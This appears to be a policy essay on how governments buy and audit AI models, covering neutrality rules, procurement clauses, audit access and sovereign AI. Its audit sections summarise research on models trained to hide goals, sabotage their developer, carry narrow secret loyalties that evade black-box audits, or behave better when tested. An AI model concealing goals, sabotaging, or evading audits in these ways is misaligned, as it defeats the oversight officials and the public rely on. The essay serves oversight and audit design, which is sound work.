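The next table matches the memo and the three versions of the clause with the six channels of influence.

| Channel | Most relevant terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training and model specification | Government benchmarks; the developer's own bias tests, if an agency asks | Expose a slant that someone thinks to test for |
| System prompts and filters | Disclosure of prompts and filters, if an agency asks; records of sources and steps | Expose many of them; the March draft would have blocked filters that enforce company policy |
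| Usage policy | Vendor must supply it; the clause overrides terms that conflict with it | Expose it; the March draft would have blocked most of it |
| Updates, withdrawal and cut-off | Seven-day notice; 15 or 30 days with old and new models together | Expose some changes and soften a withdrawal, without preventing either |
| Company staff inside agencies | Limits on seeing and using government data | Restrict what staff learn, but not what they advise |
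| Secret loyalty | Government benchmarks; documents on known biases | Leave it largely untouched |

The terms work best on influence that the developer has documented, such as in a policy, a prompt or a retirement notice. The main exception is the benchmark right, which lets an agency look for an undisclosed slant. It would still be a poor defence against a secret loyalty that appeared only on a few subjects or in response to a trigger. For example, a test of political bias might include no questions about the regulation of AI companies.

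GSA's final clause now requires contractors to pass its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which suits data protection better than the control of influence. Nvidia had asked for this over the summer, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia is right about leaks, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it. But a developer's training choices stay in the weights wherever the model runs. If a contractor installs another company's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so may have no duties to the agency under the clause, although it made most of the choices that determine the model's answers.

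The treatment of open models fits the problem of hidden influence better. The final clause defines a fully open model as one whose design, weights, code and training data are all public, and an open-weight model as one that comes without its training code and data. The exception from passing down foreign-control rules covers only fully open models. This distinction matters because an outsider can search public training data for the origin of a slant. DeepSeek's slant persisted in its downloaded weights, and those weights alone don't show how it got there.

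Neither the neutrality memo nor the GSA clause would have prevented StateChat's loss of background knowledge. The president ordered StateChat's switch to a different model, and the clause gives an agency time to test a new model only when a contractor initiates the change.

### Who does the checking

Much of the evidence about bias under these rules comes from the companies that have to show their models are unbiased. Under Vought's memo, the developer writes the model card, chooses the bias tests and reports the scores. A developer could choose tests that it knows its model will pass, and even an honest one can miss a slant that seems natural to its own staff.

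Requiring documents has some value, because a false written statement gives the government grounds to act later. The right to run benchmarks also means agencies don't have to take the vendor's word, but they need staff and test questions to use it. Zava, writing for private buyers, warns that an evaluation period is wasted if the buyer has no tests of its own. Neither rule requires an agency to run benchmarks or hire an independent evaluator.

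Contractors object that they often can't check the models themselves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that a firm building a product on someone else's model can't see the training data or the model's internal logic. It added that large developers generally sell on standard terms that they won't renegotiate for one customer. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for an AI developer whose terms it had accepted by clicking a button.

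These companies have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but their point is sound, because a promise of neutrality from a firm that can't inspect the model gives an agency very little information. GSA responded by asking contractors for "best efforts" in vetting their AI subcontractors. This is fairer to small firms but leaves the agency with less assurance about the developer. The Coalition proposed instead that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved ones. That would put the duty on the companies that can change the model, though it would also strengthen the position of the few that made the list.

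### What counts as neutral

The Coalition also argued that words such as "neutral", "nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" have no objective test, so two contracting officers could judge the same model differently. It made a similar complaint about the June draft's flat requirement that a model "must be truthful", because every current model makes some factual errors. GSA largely accepted both points. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

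The problem remains because Trump's order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the two principles. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to those principles on request. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will she could not interpret that phrase. She supports testing models for bias but wants requirements that contractors and the public can understand.

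Parts of neutrality can be tested with pairs of opposing prompts, which can show whether a model helps one party's supporters more than the other's, producing a number that a vendor can dispute. The method works less well when a question has no obvious opposite, or when people disagree about whether the two sides have equally good evidence. A model that gave equal space to a well-supported claim and a false one would score well for balance and badly for truth-seeking. Vought's memo doesn't specify which principle takes priority in such a case.

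### The government's own slant

A rule against a developer's bias also gives the government a way to impose its own. The March draft's only example of a dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the administration's opponents. The draft left out the exception in Trump's order for judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. Read strictly, it could have discouraged a contractor from offering a model that would argue a political case even when an official asked it to.

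GSA removed that example in June, but the final clause still lets officials test a model for ideological content and suspend it at any time. The March draft also let them keep the test questions secret, which would make an unfair test hard to challenge. A company that doesn't know what it will be judged on might train its model to avoid anything the current administration dislikes. If it sold the same model to the public, that training would also affect people who had no part in the contract.

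Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, told Will that the accuracy wording could still let an official "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". But he thinks the final version strikes a better balance than the drafts because so much of the political language is gone. GSA's spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had clarified what contractors must do. There is no public case of GSA suspending a model under the clause for its political answers.

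Defenders of the order can reply that a government is entitled to decide how its own tools behave. An elected administration already sets policy for its staff, and it would be strange if a software company's views counted for more in an official memo than those of the voters' representatives. This argument is good when applied to tone, priorities and the policies an official is supposed to carry out, but much weaker when applied to facts and options. An administration that trains its advisers, human or AI, to avoid unwelcome evidence will make worse decisions by its own standards.

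Agencies could reduce the risk while keeping their current test questions private. They could publish the subjects they test and the standard for passing, and release old questions after replacing them. Developers could then challenge a biased test, and researchers could run the old questions on other models to check whether the agency had held every model to the same standard.

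## Who should audit the models a government uses

GSA's clause lets an agency test a model with its own questions, but these may not reveal a deliberately hidden bias. Researchers have planted hidden goals in models and asked auditors to find them, and the auditors' success has depended heavily on what they could examine. Whom the auditors work for also matters. Every federal body that now tests frontier models answers to the president, whose officials use the same models and may prefer compliant ones.

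### What an auditor can examine

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only question the model and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and activations (the numbers the model computes while working on an answer) and retrain a copy to see what changes. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's own material, such as training data, code and internal test results. The table applies these categories to the earlier example of a minister who asks about outside testing of AI models.

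| Access | What the auditor could do | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Request the memo many times and count which option comes first | A bias on a subject, or in a situation, that she doesn't try |
| White-box | Look for internal signs that the model treats AI regulation differently from other regulation | Signs that nobody yet knows how to read |
| Training data and company records | Search for examples that disparage testing laws, and find out who added them | Altered records, or harmful data that looks innocent |

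Outside auditors often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because it produces direct evidence about the system being tested, works on any model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It can also catch faults that lie outside the weights. The employee who made Grok talk about South Africa in May 2025 had edited its system prompt, so an auditor examining only the weights would have missed the change. A government needs to test the complete system its officials use, even if it can also inspect the weights.

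### The 2025 auditing experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the scoring that developers use during training, and to conceal that goal from anyone who asked. The model did things that would earn a high score whether or not they helped the user, such as recommending bottled water too often. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

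Three of the four teams found the goal. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI auditors, which provides some evidence about which methods work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts a person can read. Questioning the model worked well once the auditor knew what to ask about. In one run, an interpretability tool led the auditor to suspect that the model favored bottled water, and the auditor confirmed this by asking the model questions.

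One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs. Still, the experiment is a warning to any agency that can only question its models. If such an agency finds no bias, it can conclude only that the model passed those tests, not that it has no hidden goal.

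### What auditing tools can find now

The largest test of auditing tools so far included a bias that a developer might want. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation, and others slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model, usually with one extra tool, and had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

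The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58% using the best tool. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. One version of the model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this bias in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, but in 15 using the best tools.

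The best tools in this test were black-box, which seems to contradict the 2025 experiment. But the investigator couldn't search the training data, which had been one of the two most useful methods in the earlier task. The black-box access also went beyond what officials have, because a normal chat window doesn't let the user bypass the chat format. An agency could ask its supplier for this kind of access, which would require little from the developer and wouldn't involve handing over the weights.

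Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Someone planting a real loyalty would try to make it hard to find, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often an audit would succeed.

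Human auditors are still useful, partly because AI auditors can collect good evidence and then overlook it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. An AI auditor working alone produced about 2,100 test conversations but exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. A human researcher read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The test was easy, however, because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide.

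Secret loyalties are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances. Black-box audits missed the loyalty even when the auditors knew what those circumstances were. Auditors who knew which politician to ask about did somewhat better but still usually failed. Checking the training data worked better, because an AI monitor could pick out planted examples. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data.

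A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. Keeping the test questions secret, as GSA's March draft allowed, doesn't stop a model from noticing that a question looks artificial.

### Who tests models for the US government

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, works by agreement with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements announced in May that let it evaluate models before and after public release. The agreements are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and they allow testing in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The testing focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI has checked whether Chinese models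 repeat their government's talking points, but it appears to have published no test of whether an American model favours its own developer.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order giving the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, a role in reviewing AI models. The order invites developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency set the tests, which measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The framework is voluntary, and because the process is classified, the government could expand or narrow it without telling the public.

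Agencies can also test the models they buy. GSA's clause gives civilian agencies a contractual right to run benchmarks, and the Pentagon tests new versions before installing them. These agencies have the strongest legal basis for testing, but a right to run benchmarks does not include access to the weights or the training data.

No federal body appears to have general legal authority to demand a developer's weights and training records to check for a hidden loyalty. CAISI can therefore examine a downloaded DeepSeek model without anyone's permission, but it needs OpenAI's consent to do the same with the model behind ChatGPT. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration urging it to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI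 safety, security* (2026). Their letter mainly concerned security threats, including models that escape their test environments, rather than slanted advice.

### The president's conflict of interest

The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that the executive branch has good reason to catch a model that secretly serves its developer, because such a model would work against the officials using it. But a model that secretly served the president or a powerful official might help the people in charge of testing it. The foundation therefore wants an evaluator outside the executive branch.

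A president would have several ways to obtain such a model. The executive branch awards contracts, grants security approvals, controls chip exports and can sue companies for antitrust violations. It might not have to ask, since a developer that wants government business can guess what officials would like. The foundation also points out that officials who have the access they need to check a model have a chance to shape it. An official who sees the test results can tell the company which answers to change.

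There is precedent for pressure of this kind, though not for a secret loyalty. The foundation cites the Biden administration's efforts to make social media companies remove posts. Two lower courts found that these efforts probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. In the more recent campaign against Anthropic, an administration publicly used its buying power against a developer.

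I think the foundation is too confident that officials will look for loyalty to a developer just because they have a reason to. The Pentagon put Grok on GenAI.mil without publishing any test of whether the government's version defers to Elon Musk. An official who championed a purchase may not want to discover that it was a mistake, and some officials have ties to the companies they buy from. An outside evaluator would therefore help detect loyalty to a developer too, so the case for one is stronger than the foundation suggests.

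The executive's incentives can also change with a new president, who would be eager to expose a model that had secretly served their predecessor. But by then the model might have been in use for years, and the developer might have deleted it.

The foundation suggests placing the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. Another version of the essay, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. Either body would have a legal right to test the models government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

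Congress is not neutral either, since a majority party could tell the evaluator to target a company it disliked or to look only for bias against its own side. Requiring the evaluator to publish its methods and report to both parties would make this harder.

Both versions of the essay urge independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, because congressional staff largely use the same products as the public. Such tests would not cover Claude Gov or the models OpenAI adapts for the Pentagon. The foundation also hopes that a developer under pressure could tell an official that auditors would detect any planted loyalty, but with current tools the developer could honestly say only that auditors might detect it.

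### Secrecy, expertise, cost and weights

An evaluator working for Congress would still depend on the executive branch for access to classified systems. The executive decides what is secret and who may see it, so it could delay an audit by withholding clearances. The evaluator could report classified findings to the congressional intelligence committees, but the public would have to trust the committees' account of the result. Members of Congress already complain about being left out. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while officials worked with companies on secret safety measures.

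Skilled auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. The researcher who caught all three saboteurs does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, and few people outside the developers have comparable experience. GAO would probably have to hire some of its auditors from the companies they would audit. It could save labour by using AI auditors, but the same companies make those. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used Claude as their investigator. A government checking Claude for loyalty to Anthropic would do better to use another developer's model.

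A rough calculation shows how the work grows. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test each possible principal in each situation where a loyalty might appear, with perhaps 20 conversations for each combination. Banerjee counted about 25 high-priority principals. If the auditor tried 100 situations, she would need:

25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 conversations

An AI auditor could manage that, but a person would have to read the most suspicious conversations. Adding the 2,000 or so insiders at the top of Banerjee's range would raise the total to about 4 million. The auditor would also need comparison runs, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal, and would have to repeat everything for each new version.

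Developers' main objection to white-box access is that someone could steal the weights. A thief could run the model without the company's safeguards, and a foreign state could study it for weaknesses. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes the risk seriously but argues that it should not prevent safety-critical evaluations. Auditors could work on the developer's computers, so the weights never leave the company. They would then need proof that the model on those computers is the one the government uses, and Forethought's digital fingerprint of the weights would provide it.

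### Other ways to check a model

Congress could also make developers report more about their models, preserve records of what the models do in government, or require models to follow the law. The table compares these options with a congressional evaluator.

| Proposal | Who would receive the information | Loyalty to the developer | Loyalty to the president or an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator working for Congress | Congress and, where possible, the public | Could find it, given deep enough access | Could find it, given deep enough access |
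| Company reports to the Pentagon | The Pentagon | Might reveal a rogue employee's work | Little help if the Pentagon's leaders are involved |
| Logs and automatic flags | Oversight bodies | Could reveal a pattern across many answers | Could also reveal unlawful orders |
| Law-following training | Nobody, unless the model reports its refusals | Little effect on lawful but slanted advice | Could stop the model from helping with a crime |

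The company reports come from the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their weights and training, and any suspected sabotage. They would also have to report models that had evaded safeguards or taken worrying actions unprompted.

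Companies would confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of recognising it as serious.

A secret loyalty has to get into a model somehow, so knowing who can alter the model's training would help an investigator more than most of what agencies now receive. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, so if a chief executive had ordered the loyalty, his own company would be responsible for disclosing it. The rule also needs to specify whether its threshold applies to an agreement's ceiling or to actual spending. The ceilings of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements were all above the threshold, so a rule based on ceilings could cover all four companies. Actual spending may be much lower,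 and a rule based on it might cover far fewer.

The annual defence authorisation bill could carry rules like these, since Congress has to pass one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. This year's proposals include bans on buying from certain sources and frameworks for judging supply-chain risk, which might affect AI suppliers, depending on the final wording.

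Two other parts of the bill would be useful templates for an audit law. The Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, and Congress could use the same penalty if the Pentagon obstructed an audit. Both versions contain "right-to-repair" terms, which aim to make the military less dependent on manufacturers for repairs. An AI auditor similarly depends on the developer for the information she needs. Congress would probably have to address model weights and training data explicitly, since a right to repair a vehicle doesn't obviously include a right to inspect a model.

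Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses more on how a government might misuse AI. It proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use that would legally count as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance. Forethought also recommends expanding GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security and strengthening protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress. It argues that developers can't do this monitoring themselves because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

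Logs would also help an auditor look for slanted advice. A large department might already have enough memos on file for her to detect a slant in how the model orders options. The model would have written these memos for real work rather than for a test it might detect. But real memos differ in their subjects and instructions, so she would have to confirm any pattern with controlled questions. The logs would need strong protection because they would gather officials' unfinished thinking in one place, where a foreign intelligence service or a vindictive superior could exploit it.

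Law-following AI means training models used in government to obey the law as well as their instructions. Forethought sees this as a replacement for the safeguard that people provide when they refuse orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and a fully obedient AI system would not have. Forethought concedes that basic questions remain open, including which laws a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them. It also accepts that some of its proposed rules could slow the adoption of AI, which would be a serious drawback if foreign rivals moved faster.

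Training of this kind would do little about biased advice, because a model breaks no law by always listing its developer's preferred option first. It could even increase the developer's influence, because lawyers often disagree about what the law permits and someone would have to decide which reading the model learned. If the developer decided, the Pentagon would face the same dispute it had with Anthropic, but the limit would be in the model's weights instead of in a contract that officials could read. Congress could prevent some of this by writing a short list of minimum rules itself, starting with one that few people would dispute, such as a ban on helping anyone overthrow the civilian government.

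## Demands for national control: what sovereign AI would and would not change

Congress could give an American auditor the legal right to examine the weights of Claude or ChatGPT. The British or French parliament could pass a similar law but would struggle to enforce it on a company whose headquarters, senior staff and records are in California. It could fine the company's local branch or threaten to ban its products, but it could not easily search the main offices or compel engineers to testify. A foreign customer also has to worry about the developer's home government, which could order the company to cut off a ministry abroad or, in theory, to change what the model tells that ministry.

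Many governments have responded by calling for "sovereign AI". Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes this as the idea that countries should control the models, computing infrastructure and data they depend on. In practice, politicians use the phrase for anything from a local data centre running an American model to a model that public universities have trained from scratch. These arrangements differ greatly in how much influence they leave to a foreign developer.

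### The cut-off of June 2026

A developer can decide on its own to cut off a foreign government. In September 2025 Microsoft, enforcing its own terms of service, disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

On Friday 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now under export controls. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the company would need a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States. The order covered every foreign national,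 including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working, so a ministry that used those was unaffected.

The administration had heard that another company could jailbreak one of the models, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Whichever side was right, the allies who lost access had no part in the decision.

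Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, though the British government disputes this account. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

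Washington restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Nobody has identified a decision by an allied government that came out differently because of the interruption. The models had been available for only a few days, so few officials can have come to rely on them. Losing access would have been much more disruptive for a ministry that had built its daily work around a model for two years.

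In September the White House went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait until US officials had tested their new models before sharing them with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and the EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

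Britain regained early access to models for testing on 12 October, after lobbying by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. A government worried about hidden influence may be harmed more by losing the tests than by losing the product, because a ministry can write its own memos for three weeks but can't check a model its testers have never seen.

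There is no public case of the US government ordering a developer to change a model's advice for a foreign customer. But its purchasing rules could have a weaker influence on that advice. US agencies may buy only models that follow the administration's two principles on truth and neutrality. If a developer retrains its general model to meet those principles, British and French officials who use the model get the retrained version too.

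### Four arrangements outside the United States

Britain has mostly accepted its dependence on American developers and has tried to stay close to them. The British technology department (DSIT)'s *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) records a "shared intention" to work together, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses almost the same words. The OpenAI agreement, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* describes as non-binding, covers security research, possible investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services. In the same month, Google Cloud agreed to train civil servants for free and extend its services across public institutions, which gives company staff a say in how officials learn to use AI. Australia has followed Britain's model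 and signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026).

Such memorandums do lead to products. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, that will start by advising people on jobs and training. But the memorandum states only shared intentions, so Britain had no commitments it could enforce in June.

France has a domestic supplier, Mistral. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the services and several linked public bodies access to the company's models. The models run on French infrastructure, and the ministry's own AI agency manages the agreement. In June President Emmanuel Macron said France wouldn't buy models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight, DW reported. The arrangement removes Washington's most direct means of cutting off the service, but it leaves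 French officers dependent on one French company. The ministry has not published what it is allowed to inspect.

Switzerland has gone furthest towards openness. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to release Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Openness did not make the model neutral. Its makers wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" for contested questions, based on values such as consensus and neutrality, and someone had to decide what those values require.

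Through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help foreign governments build data centres at home and to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens. In return, partner countries are to invest in OpenAI's wider infrastructure programme. OpenAI coordinates the work with the US government. Chatham House mentions projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. A partner country may gain control over where its data is stored, but OpenAI has not offered to hand over the weights of its closed models. On the channels of developer influence discussed here, a partner is not much better placed than Britain.

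| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Where the model runs | What the state may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The developers | The developers' or cloud companies' computers | New models before release, while the developers and Washington agree |
| French forces with Mistral | Mistral; anyone, for its open models | French infrastructure | Unpublished |
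| Apertus | Anyone | Any suitable computer | Weights, code and training data |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI, for its closed models | Partly in local data centres | No announced right to examine closed weights |

### The American worry about Chinese models

Some American lawmakers have the same fear about China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They wrote that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", including their priorities and assumptions, and that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". A French minister could make the same argument about ChatGPT and Washington.

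The cases in the report concern businesses rather than ministries, but they show how dependence grows. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash, a delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the main online library of open models.

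The most useful example for a government is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Its American maker, Anysphere, built it on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised the original. A ministry that buys a "national" model from a local company could discover after signing the contract that it was built on a foreign one. The committees therefore want a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components.

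Evidence seems to conflict on how easily whoever holds a model's weights can change it. Stripping most of the safeguards from the newest open-weight model made by China's Zhipu, also called Z.ai, cost an estimated $4,400 and cut refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That suggests that whoever holds the weights can change a model cheaply. But a Ugandan company's local-language chatbot, adapted from Qwen-3, still repeats Beijing's preferred narratives about China, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, which cites research by the China Media Project.

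This is probably because refusals are easy to see and count, so an engineer can train against them and check the result. A slant is spread over thousands of subjects, and teaching a model a new language does not remove it as a side effect.

The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers. GSA's draft term, which would have allowed only American AI, went further. The chairs have a reasonable argument about influence, since CAISI still found DeepSeek's slant when it tested downloaded weights. But they are also arguing for American industry. They propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, which would give other countries models with American influence instead of Chinese influence.

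### What each option would remove

The next table sets four options against the six channels of influence. It assumes that the developer of the first three is foreign.

| Channel | Foreign hosted service | Closed foreign model on national computers | Adapted open-weight model | Nationally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and model specification | Remains | Remains | Weaker, but hard to remove | Passes to the domestic builder |
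| System prompts and filters | Developer can change them at any time | State can control them, if the contract allows | State controls them | State or domestic builder controls them |
| Usage policy | Remains, and the developer can enforce it | Remains on paper | Only the licence terms | Domestic terms |
| Updates, withdrawal and cut-off | Immediate effect | Copy keeps running but ages | Copy keeps running; later versions may never come | No foreign developer, but foreign chips |
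| Company staff | Possible | Likely, to install and maintain it | Usually a contractor's staff | Domestic staff |
| Secret loyalty | Remains | Remains | Remains, but an auditor can examine the weights | Could serve a domestic principal |

Moving a closed model onto national computers mainly solves the June problem. If the machines have no live connection to the developer, nobody abroad can switch the model off or rewrite its instructions overnight. The developer would still need a licence to send the next version if its government imposed controls again. Owning the computers also does not always mean holding the weights in a usable form. A developer can deliver them encrypted, so that the ministry can run the model but its experts can't read the weights. The state would then have paid for its own data centre but could still examine the model only by questioning it. The weights also still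 reflect the developer's training, whether or not they are encrypted.

An adapted open-weight model gives the state's own experts far more to examine, because they hold the weights and can read them. No government can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. Even the American rule of January 2025 that would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models exempted published weights, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, and Washington withdrew the rule before it took effect. The risk is that later versions will be restricted. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A country that adapts a 2026 version of DeepSeek or Qwen may understand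 that model well by 2028 but have no newer version to replace it.

A government that has a model trained at home still depends on a developer's training choices. That developer may be a national champion with its own interest in AI rules and government contracts. France's Mistral has as much reason as OpenAI to prefer light regulation. The government does gain a developer that is easier to inspect and prosecute. But officials may find a domestic company harder to criticise, because ministers who have spent years and public money on a national model won't want to hear that it is biased.

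If a ministry trains the model itself, the state gains more influence over it, and citizens and opposition parties would need protection from that influence. The Ugandan chatbot also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. This tendency could have come from Qwen or from the local training, and the published finding doesn't establish which, but a government might be content with it either way. Apertus offers the best protection so far, because anyone, including a political opponent of the government, can examine how its makers built it.

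### What independence costs

The main drawback of sovereign AI is weaker capability. Nolan notes that Mistral's models lag behind their American rivals and that Europe has no other frontier developer. An official with a weaker model may get a poorer summary or miss a relevant law. This happens every day, whereas a hostile cut-off may never happen. A government that accepts a 10% worse assistant to avoid a 1% slant has made a bad trade, unless the slant affects the few decisions it cares about most.

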